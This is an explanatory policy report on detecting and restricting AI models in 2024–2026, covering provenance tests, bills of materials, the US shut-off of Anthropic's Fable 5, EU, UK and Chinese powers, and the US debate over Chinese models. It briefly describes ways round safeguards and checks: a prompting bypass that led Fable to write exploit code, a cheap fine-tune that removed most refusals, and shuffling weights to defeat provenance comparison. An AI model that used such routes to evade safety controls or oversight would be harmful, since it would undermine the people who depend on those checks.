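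An investigator can learn something about the tokeniser even without the files. Many APIs charge by the token, so they report how many tokens a prompt contained. The investigator can send unusual strings, such as rare Chinese phrases or long runs of punctuation, and compare the counts with those from Kimi's or DeepSeek's published tokeniser. If the counts differ, and the service hasn't altered the prompts, the product is probably using another tokeniser.

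A hash identifies only exact copies of a file. According to Uren, DoorDash told the committees that it uses hashes to validate model files, which confirms that the file it loads is the one it approved. The same check would not help an inspector with Composer 2, because its hash matches nothing Moonshot published.

### Comparing weights

With both sets of weights, an investigator can measure how alike they are. One simple measure takes the same block of weights from each model, treats each block as a long list of numbers, a and b, and computes the cosine similarity:

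cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Identical lists score 1. Two models that started from different random numbers score close to 0, because the positive and negative products nearly cancel out. Two unrelated random lists of n numbers typically score about 1 ÷ √n, which is 0.00025 for a block of 16 million weights. Real weights are not perfectly random, so investigators also need to check how unrelated models score in practice, but related models usually score much higher than unrelated ones.

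This gap is why the method should still work after heavy retraining. If further training added a change as large as the original weights and unrelated to them in direction, the cosine would fall to 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights far less than that. Even if the change were three times as large as the original weights, the cosine would be 1 ÷ √10, or about 0.32, which is more than a thousand times the chance level. A merged model made by averaging two unrelated models of equal size would score about 0.71 against each parent. Compression mostly rounds the numbers, so the score stays high, and the method would catch the compressed versions of R1 that a search by hash misses.

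A developer can defeat the simple measure without retraining the model. A layer consists of many units whose order is arbitrary. If the developer shuffles them and shuffles the connections to the next layer in the same way, the model produces the same outputs, but its weights no longer line up with the original's and the cosine drops to nearly 0. The investigator then has to match each unit in one model to its counterpart in the other before comparing them, which takes more work, especially if the developer has removed layers.

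Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because distillation copies no weights from one model to the other. The comparison would trace DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B only to Meta's Llama. Only its name and documentation connect it to DeepSeek, unless the investigator examines its outputs.

### Tests on outputs alone

It is easy to ask a model what it is, but the answer proves very little. A company can begin every conversation with an instruction telling the model to give the product's name. Even without one, a model gives the answer that its training made likely. A model trained on another model's conversations may have learned that model's name, so "I am Kimi" could come from a model with no Kimi weights in it.

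Statistical tests are more promising. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test based on the observation that a derived model's outputs usually remain similar to its parent's. The test measures how similar the suspect model's outputs are to those of its supposed parent, and compares this with their similarity to the outputs of models known to be unrelated. It requires only the ability to query the models, not their files.

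Suppose an investigator gives 1,000 unfinished sentences to the suspect model and the banned model, and they predict the same next word 640 times. By itself this means little, because all competent models finish many sentences alike. But if the closest unrelated model matches the suspect only 520 times, the difference is 12 percentage points. Sampling error would typically account for about 2, so chance is a poor explanation. The investigator has to repeat the comparison with every unrelated model in the control group, and each repetition is another opportunity for chance to produce a misleading result. Nikolić and colleagues use multiple hypothesis testing, a set of statistical methods that allows for this.

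The test was tried on two collections totaling more than 600 models. Its precision was 90–95%, so 5–10% of the derivations it reported were false. Its recall was 80–90%, so it missed 10–20% of the models that were derived. These are good results for a method that doesn't examine a model's internals.

The models in the two collections had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. The smallest distilled DeepSeek models fall within the tested range, but the models most likely to be inside a commercial product are mostly larger. The error rates could be higher or lower for large models.

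The collections also reflect how people normally derive models, not how a developer would retrain one to hide its parent. Some changes in behaviour can be made cheaply. The committees' report gives the example of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. According to Bot Mutiny, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's rate of refusing dangerous requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A test that relied on a model's characteristic refusals would fail after such a change. One that samples ordinary sentences should hold up better, because so small a budget probably leaves most of the model's other behaviour intact. With enough further training, though, the similarity must eventually fall to the level of unrelated models. A merged model poses a related problem because it may resemble each parent only moderately.

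Distillation can cause the opposite error, a false positive. If an American start-up trains a Llama model on R1's answers, the model learns to write like R1, and a test of its outputs may flag it as R1's descendant. Whether that flag is wrong depends on whether "developed using" in the DHS order includes training on R1's answers. If it does, the flag is correct, and a comparison of weights would miss a banned model. Until DHS settles the question, nobody can state a test's error rate for this order.

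US security agencies concluded in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. If they are right, a Chinese model and an American product may also write alike because both learned from the same American model. An investigator would need to include that American model in the comparison, but its developer may not permit the necessary queries.

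A finished product is harder to test than a bare model because its maker may add instructions to each prompt, filter the answers, or divide the work among several models. DoorDash's co-founder has said that one internal system sends some tasks to Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If a product sent only one request in ten to the banned model, the 12-point difference in the example would shrink to about 1.2 points, less than the sampling error. The investigator would need about 100 times as many prompts to detect the smaller difference as reliably.

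### A thousand products, 95 flags

Even an accurate test gives misleading results when its target is rare. In an invented example, a government examines 1,000 products, 5% of which are built on a banned model. Its test is a good one, catching 95% of those products and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest.

Products built on the banned model: 1,000 × 5% = 50, of which the test flags 50 × 95% = 47.5

Other products: 1,000 × 95% = 950, of which the test flags 950 × 5% = 47.5

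The government gets about 48 true alarms and 48 false ones. If it removed all the flagged products, about half of the suppliers it punished would have done nothing wrong, and it would still have missed two or three products that contain the model.

For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the test could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 950 products that don't use the banned model, or 0.6%. Precision figures from a benchmark can't establish whether a test meets that standard, because precision depends on how many of the models tested are really derived. Assuming for illustration that half the cases in a benchmark were true derivations, a test with 85% recall and 92.5% precision, the midpoints of the ranges that Nikolić and colleagues report, would have a false-alarm rate of about 7%. Among the 1,000 products, the same test would raise about 43 true alarms and 65 false ones,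 so its precision would fall to about 40%.

A second test helps if it errs on different products. If the government applied another test with the same 95% and 5% rates to the flagged products, about 45 true alarms and 2 false ones would remain. But the same distilled model could mislead two tests that both examine outputs, and the second would then add little. Comparing weights is a better second step because it uses different evidence, and after the first test the government has to demand files from only 95 suppliers instead of 1,000.

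A flag is therefore a reason to question a supplier, but a weak reason to remove its product. Contractors must report a banned product within three business days of identifying it, and a flag with an even chance of being wrong probably does not count as identification. Cautious contractors might report flagged products anyway, and the agency would then receive many reports about products that contain no DeepSeek model.

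### An AI bill of materials

The alternative is to make suppliers declare what they used. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended a standard for model provenance and an "AI bill of materials". In manufacturing, a bill of materials lists a product's parts. Software companies already produce a version that lists the code libraries in a program, so that when someone finds a flaw in a library, customers can check whether they are exposed.

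For a ban like the DHS order, an AI bill of materials would have to go beyond the name of the model. Take the case-file tool described earlier, which a contractor made by training R1's weights further. A useful entry for it would contain:

- the base model (DeepSeek-R1), its developer and the hash of the original files;
- each later change to the weights, with who made it and when;
- any other models whose outputs went into the training data;
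- where the finished model runs, and the hash of its current files;
- any other models to which the product can send a request.

With this entry, a civilian agency could tell within minutes that it had to remove the tool. DHS could also use the third item to apply the order to distilled models, if it chose the broad reading. Without that item, the American start-up's Llama model would appear unrelated to DeepSeek.

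Checking a declared base model is easier than searching for an undeclared one, because an auditor who has the finished weights need only compare them with the declared model's. Making sure that the supplier left nothing out requires a comparison with every model that might be there. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to a paper quoted by longform.social, but derivatives usually stay close to their base, so the auditor may not need to check each one. A ban on one developer also narrows the search to that developer's models. An auditor looking for DeepSeek could compare the product with a few dozen DeepSeek releases, while a ban on all Chinese models would require far more comparisons.

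The auditor needs the weights, however, and companies guard them. Anysphere had no obvious reason to give customers the weights of Composer 2, since they might copy them. A government could let an independent laboratory compare the models and report only the result, or have the supplier run an agreed program on its own machines. In the second case, someone would still have to confirm that the files the program examined were the ones used to serve customers.

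Even someone with a model's weights cannot reliably tell which model wrote its training examples. The collection Bespoke-Stratos-17k is labelled as R1's work, but if someone mixes it into a larger collection and drops the label, a developer who uses the larger one may honestly declare only "public mathematics problems". Errors pass down a supply chain in the same way. Each company can only repeat what its supplier stated, so one careless entry makes all the later ones wrong.

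The declaration also goes out of date. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, which is reassuring for anyone planning a ban, but a supplier can switch to a banned model just as fast. The customer of a hosted product would not notice the change. If an agency collected bills of materials once a year, its record would be accurate only for the day suppliers filled in the form. It would need to require suppliers to report each change of model, and perhaps run surprise tests on outputs. A flag in such a test could at least show that a product no longer behaved like its declared model.

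A mandatory bill of materials would have worked well in the 2026 cases whose details are known, because each company already had the information and outsiders would not have had to uncover it. DoorDash had a record of the model families it had deployed, although its $5,000 threshold would be too high for a ban that forbids any use. Airbnb knew that it was using Qwen, and Anysphere knew what Composer 2 was built on long before its customers did.

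A company that means to deceive its customer, however, can fill in the form falsely. The main deterrent is the penalty. A federal contractor that lies about its product risks a suit under the False Claims Act, and a programmer who knows the truth may report it. Technical tests add to the risk, even with their present error rates, because a supplier can't be sure that nobody will run one.

Trump administration officials at the Treasury and White House have discussed a simpler kind of declaration, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters in the report carried by The Straits Times. The aim was to discourage use of the models without restricting it, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. A public notice would inform customers, but it would also give companies a commercial reason to describe a heavily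 retrained model as their own. The rule would have to specify how much retraining, if any, is enough for a Chinese model to count as American.

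## Orders aimed at the model itself, 2024 to 2026

Some governments have claimed the power to have an AI model switched off, withdrawn or erased, to punish people for keeping it, or to stop its developer from sending it abroad. These powers apply to the model itself, whereas a disclosure rule lets a company keep using the model and a ban on use leaves it in existence. On 12 June 2026 the US government used a power of this kind against two Anthropic models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either of them.

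### The shut-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards through prompting. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

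The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without publishing a rule. Lawyers at Mayer Brown explain on Mondaq that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

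Under the letter, Americans could still have used both models. But Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

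One letter was enough to cut off customers because Anthropic alone controlled the weights. Customers used the models through Anthropic's own services or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and never received the weights, so they had no copy to run when Anthropic suspended access.

While the service was off, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Everyone who came back to Fable got the new classifier, including people who would have preferred the old version. When a model's weights have been published, its developer cannot update the copies that other people hold in this way.

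It is disputed whether the shut-off removed a danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In the company's tests, every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding. If the finding is right, the letter made a model unavailable for 19 days, but the ability that had caused the alarm was still easily available in other models.

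The legal basis was also doubtful. For years the department had not treated remote use of software as an export, and Mayer Brown's lawyers cite three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to that person. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

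Rozenshtein considers the weights "the cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. The department's legal case would therefore have been strongest against a transfer of weights, which nobody can reverse, and it was weakest against remote access, which Anthropic could end in an evening.

### Who would get the letter for a published model

If the department wanted the same result for R1, it could write to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek is in China and has little reason to obey. Even if DeepSeek complied, it could only close its app, website and API and delete its own download pages. A letter to Hugging Face, an American company, could get the original files removed, along with whatever mirrors and derivatives the department managed to list. The department would also need to write to NVIDIA, Amazon and every other company that serves the model to customers. It would then have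 to look for people who hold a copy and whose names it doesn't know.

American export rules would do little to support a ban on a released model, because they make an exception for widely disseminated software. According to the Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic could plausibly have invoked this exception. The argument is far stronger for files that anyone may download for free.

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the export control list, but only those of advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the National Law Review, the administration never removed the text from the regulations, so it could revive the controls without new rulemaking. The government could use the revived controls against an American developer only while the weights were still private, and constitutional limits might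 protect a developer that wanted to publish them.

The shut-off also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models they can download. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next". That month the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. A French business that downloaded them could keep using the model even if the American or Chinese government ordered it withdrawn.

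### Withdrawal and recall under the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a standing power to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The only express condition is that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, also lets the Commission request lesser measures, such as steps to reduce a serious risk. Before the Commission requests any measure, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers in that dialogue.

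Under the Act, this is a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so they apply to DeepSeek. Collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in the EU would be harder.

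Providers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 111(3) of the Act, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. R1 is one of these, so the Commission has a firmer basis for acting against DeepSeek's later models than against R1.

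A withdrawal is unlikely to be the Commission's first step. The AI Office prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes withdrawal as a measure for serious cases. The office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

If the Commission asked a provider to recall published weights, it would first have to decide what "recall" means for a model, because the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal is any measure aiming to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both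 definitions depend on the measure's aim, so if the Commission applied them to models by analogy, a provider could comply without recovering any copies.

Under that reading, the provider could at least comply. It could delete its download pages, close its hosted service to people in the EU, announce the recall, ask repositories to remove the mirrors, and write to the companies it knows are running the model. But if it had used the MIT licence, as DeepSeek did for R1, it could not demand that those companies stop. For a future model, a developer could write a licence that ends when a regulator orders a recall. Law-abiding companies would then have to delete their copies, which would probably end most commercial use in the EU but would not affect people who ignore licences.

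The Commission could not send the same request to everyone else, because Article 93 applies to providers. A repository that stores another company's model does not become its provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who trains a model further generally becomes the provider of the result only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few people who adapt R1 come near that threshold. National authorities can act against a particular product built on the model only if they find it and it presents a risk.

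### Orders to erase a model

Data-protection authorities may be able to order a developer to erase a model as well as withdraw it. In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, which is guidance for national authorities, not an order. Under the opinion, if a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the erasure of the unlawfully used part of the training data. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the measure is proportionate.

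A model's treatment under the GDPR depends largely on whether its weights count as personal data. The weights contain no list of names, but a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text. The EDPB asks whether someone could, with means reasonably likely to be used, extract personal data about the people in the training set or obtain it through ordinary prompts. If the likelihood of each is insignificant, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, even if the training was unlawful. Authorities have to decide this case by case, and they should examine a model that anyone can download more strictly than one that only a company's own staff can use.

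Suppose a developer trains a model on a leaked file containing the home address of a doctor in Graz, and anyone who types her name into the model gets the address. She complains, and the authority finds that the developer had no right to use the file and that deleting it from the training data would not change the finished weights. The developer could train a new model without the file, or add a filter to its own service that blocks the address. If the authority considered neither sufficient, it could order the model erased.

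If only the developer hosts a model, it can stop anyone from getting the doctor's address from the model again by deleting the weights from its servers and backups. Once the weights have been published, every copy made earlier will still give the address, even if the developer deletes its own copies and takes down the download page.

The GDPR allows for this difficulty to some extent. If a company must erase personal data it has made public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data, but does not make it responsible for getting the data back.

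The authority could then turn to the companies that run their own copies in the EU. The EDPB expects each of them to have appropriately assessed whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The authority could order a company to stop running its copy or to delete it, but it would have to proceed company by company, and the GDPR's household exemption would put private users out of its reach.

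An authority could therefore remove a model from the businesses it supervises if it had enough time and knew which ones were using it. South Korea's regulator has ordered one company to destroy a model. The European inquiries into DeepSeek dealt with the service and did not lead to an order to erase a published model.

### Making possession a crime

To cover a copy on a private disk, a government has to prohibit possessing it. In February 2025 the UK government announced an offence of this kind for AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, and on the 25th it introduced the offence in the House of Commons as part of the Crime and Policing Bill. A clause in a bill creates no liability until Parliament has passed it and it has come into force, and no one can be guilty for possession that ended before then.

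The bill as introduced makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse). The term covers anything made or adapted to create such images or help create them, including programs and information in electronic form. A file of weights is information in electronic form, so a person could commit the offence without running the model. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

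The prosecution has to prove what the tool was made or adapted for. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator that Runway removed from Hugging Face in 2024, could produce abuse images, but nobody made it for that purpose, so its ordinary users would commit no offence by keeping it. If someone trained it further on abuse images, the resulting file would be illegal. This file is often a small add-on to a general image model, so the illegal part may be a tiny fraction of what is on the disk.

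Police would usually find such a file after seizing a computer for another reason, such as a report that its owner had shared illegal images or offered to make them. The training pictures, the file's name, the owner's messages and the images the file had been used to produce could help show its purpose. With a list of hashes, investigators could automatically recognise exact copies of known tools. The bill would also let border officers require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop for inspection if they reasonably suspect that the traveller poses a sexual risk to children.

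A similar offence for a general-purpose model would be much harder to justify and enforce. The image generators have no legitimate use outside testing and investigation, so a ban on keeping them takes nothing useful from the public. People use R1 to write letters and solve mathematics problems, and nearly everyone who downloaded it would have to delete something they had acquired lawfully and used harmlessly. Police already find the image generators when they investigate people who collect abuse images. Someone who uses R1 to check spreadsheets is committing no comparable crime that police would be investigating, so to find that person they would need informants or searches of people suspected of nothing else. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill in the US, by contrast, was directed at Chinese AI generally and set penalties for importing it.

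The British approach also hindered safety testing of general models. A developer testing whether its model can generate abuse images may have to generate some, which is a crime. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment that would let authorised developers and child-protection organisations run such tests.

EU law addresses the same harm without a possession offence. From 2 December 2026, the AI Omnibus prohibits marketing, putting into service or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Keeping an unused copy of such a system appears to fall outside the ban, though other criminal laws may apply to the owner.

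Neither law removes the tools from circulation. A possession offence gives people in one country a strong reason to delete them and lets courts punish those who don't, but someone abroad can keep offering the same file.

### China's proposed export limits

The remaining option is to act before the weights are public, and for most of the leading open-weight models only China can do that. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Six of those would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

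The entry that matters most for published models would require a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model, which includes its weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three tests, any one of which is enough:

- the developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top 10 on a measure such as overall performance, number of requests or safety.

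No Chinese model released by 20 October met the first test. The largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. None of DeepSeek's did, and a developer could stay below the limit by building a slightly smaller model. The third test is harder to avoid because it is vague. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A cheap model with modest abilities could qualify simply because many people use it.

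The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the size limit as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category of sensitive information. The two law firms that have analysed the draft in detail, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin, treat training on such data as a separate ground for control. Their reading is safer for a developer to follow because it covers more models.

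The Chinese proposal reverses the American approach to Fable. The US government tried to control remote access to a model whose weights stayed where they were. The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using a restricted model through an app or an API, but the developer would need a licence to install it on infrastructure abroad (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). This rule fits the technology better because it applies at the last point where a government can still keep the weights from spreading.

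The proposed rule exempts AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not apply to R1 or any other Chinese model whose weights are already available. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish quickly. As ChinaTalk points out, a company with a model above the thresholds could keep it outside the controls by releasing it before the rule becomes final.

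China's draft export controls also do not amount to a ban on new open-weight models. The commerce ministry said it would grant automatic licences for open-source releases, allowing exports to proceed upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. An automatic licence restricts little by itself, but developers would have to tell the government about a release beforehand, and officials could later stop granting licences automatically.

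The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Since 16 October, however, one part has required companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week and went ahead with their open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to a state broadcaster's account reported in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

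Some developers have nevertheless become more cautious. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in November that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot published models with reduced hacking abilities. The draft would prohibit the export of certain AI tools for attacking critical systems.

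The timing suggests that the proposal had some influence, but it can't explain everything. Z.ai was already carrying out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministries published their draft. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons to withhold the weights of its best model, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for access to it. Copies of the earlier Qwen models still circulate, but outsiders have no copy of the new flagship's weights to pass on.

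## The dispute over a nationwide US ban, July to December 2026

The orders against DeepSeek did not apply to private companies. In the summer of 2026, a far stronger Chinese model led officials in Washington to argue over whether American businesses should keep using existing Chinese open-weight models. Chinese ministries were deciding at the same time how far to limit new open-weight releases. The argument in Washington continued through the autumn without producing a nationwide rule.

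### Kimi K3 and the options in Washington

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and was far cheaper to use than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted that one independent index ranked it second and another third, though Moonshot said the model still trailed the most powerful proprietary models.

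On 20 July, a week before Moonshot made K3 available to download, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described measures that officials had considered the year before. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office had discussed a public warning to discourage companies from using Chinese models. The White House had considered an executive order that would let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for a breach. Commerce had also circulated draft rules based on its powers over domestic supply chains.

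Axios reported that an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access. Its effect on published weights is less certain, because Zhipu (also trading as Z.ai) was already on the list when an American company ran one of its models that July. The liability order could have had much the same effect as a ban. Nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading its weights, so a cloud company could not honestly guarantee that the model was secure. The company would have to accept an open-ended risk on a cheap product or stop offering it.

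Advisers who preferred lighter regulation had blocked these efforts in 2025. K3 and White House staff changes then strengthened the efforts' supporters, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

Officials also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged on 22 July that the company had a covert platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such conduct, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models.

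The timing weakens the allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable came out on 9 June, 37 days before K3's launch, and was publicly available for only about 18 of those days because of the Commerce Department's export letter. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that Fable had probably made no difference to K3. Moonshot may still have distilled older models, but even Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

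### The companies' letters

On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote to oppose restrictions. They argued that denying American start-ups models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence", because foreign competitors could still use them. In a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of those who replied used open-weight models in their products. That figure includes founders who use American models, so it overstates how many a ban on Chinese models would affect.

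Larger companies followed on 24 July with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell. They did not name China. They argued that open-weight models "strengthen competition" and keep the gains from AI from going to only a few companies, and that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. The number of signatories grew from 25 to more than 200, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an article supporting the letter by the investor Foundation Capital. OpenAI and Google signed on 25 July, although they sell closed models that compete with K3. Nvidia had a more obvious interest in signing, since it sells chips to the people who run open-weight models.

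Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wanted policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. It also called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In a Just Security article, MacCarthy objected that the policies against distillation would let officials ban Chinese competitors based on unproven allegations. He thinks a company that believes its intellectual property was stolen should take the case to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the American market.

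### The House committees' recommendations

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee, had begun investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, before K3 appeared. In April they called reliance on Chinese AI "not a neutral commercial decision but a national security choice" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*). By late July they were more accommodating. In a letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they acknowledged that Chinese models could offer lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers, but they wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

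The report they published on 20 November takes the same position. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main restrictions among the report's 12 recommendations: the government would prohibit Chinese-developed models in its own systems and in federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. None of these is a general ban on private use, so a hotel chain without federal contracts could keep using Qwen to answer guests.

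The restrictions on federal systems would extend beyond DeepSeek to every Chinese developer. In September, for example, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The existing DHS order does not cover that use.

The chairmen also recommend a national open-weight initiative, through which the government would help build an American alternative. It would give developers public computing power, shared facilities for testing models and a guaranteed customer in the federal government. It would also arrange "lawful access" to the leading American models for training, which could mean that OpenAI or Anthropic would license developers to distill their models. The chairmen accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

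They published the report a few hours after President Trump returned from talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Trump had been notably warm towards China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Administration officials who were discussing mandatory disclosure that week hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering Beijing or American industry.

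### What the government had adopted by early December

By early December, the US government had not restricted private use nationwide. Officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report of 18 November carried by the Hindustan Times. The White House's framework for advanced models, agreed in August, explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. One person interviewed for Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described limits on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and procurement.

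| Measure | Whom it would bind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from federal systems and contracts | Agencies and contractors | In force for DeepSeek; recommended for all Chinese developers |
| Removal from sensitive infrastructure functions | Operators of critical infrastructure | Recommended by the House committees |
| Limits on federal cybersecurity grants | Organisations that receive them | Recommended by the House committees |
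| Entity List designations | American companies dealing with the developer | Threatened in July over distillation |
| Security advisory | Nobody, since it is advice | Issued in September, about distillation |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that host Chinese models | Considered in 2025, not adopted |
| Disclosure on company websites | American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

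Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicising the risks would still leave companies free to use Chinese models. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, but it does not restrict American users of published models.

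### Deterrence through uncertainty

A government can discourage the use of a model without banning it. A source close to the administration told Axios that something "slower and more durable" than a ban was happening, and pointed to purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies.

Dean Ball had predicted that officials would rely on fear, uncertainty and doubt, spread through soft guidance and warnings about possible flaws. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote, as quoted by The Decoder.

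The mechanism depends on what a sudden rule would cost a company. Suppose a bank saves $2 million a year by using Qwen instead of an American model, and replacing Qwen in a hurry would cost it $15 million. If the bank puts the chance of a restriction in the coming year at 20%, its expected loss is:

20% × $15 million = $3 million

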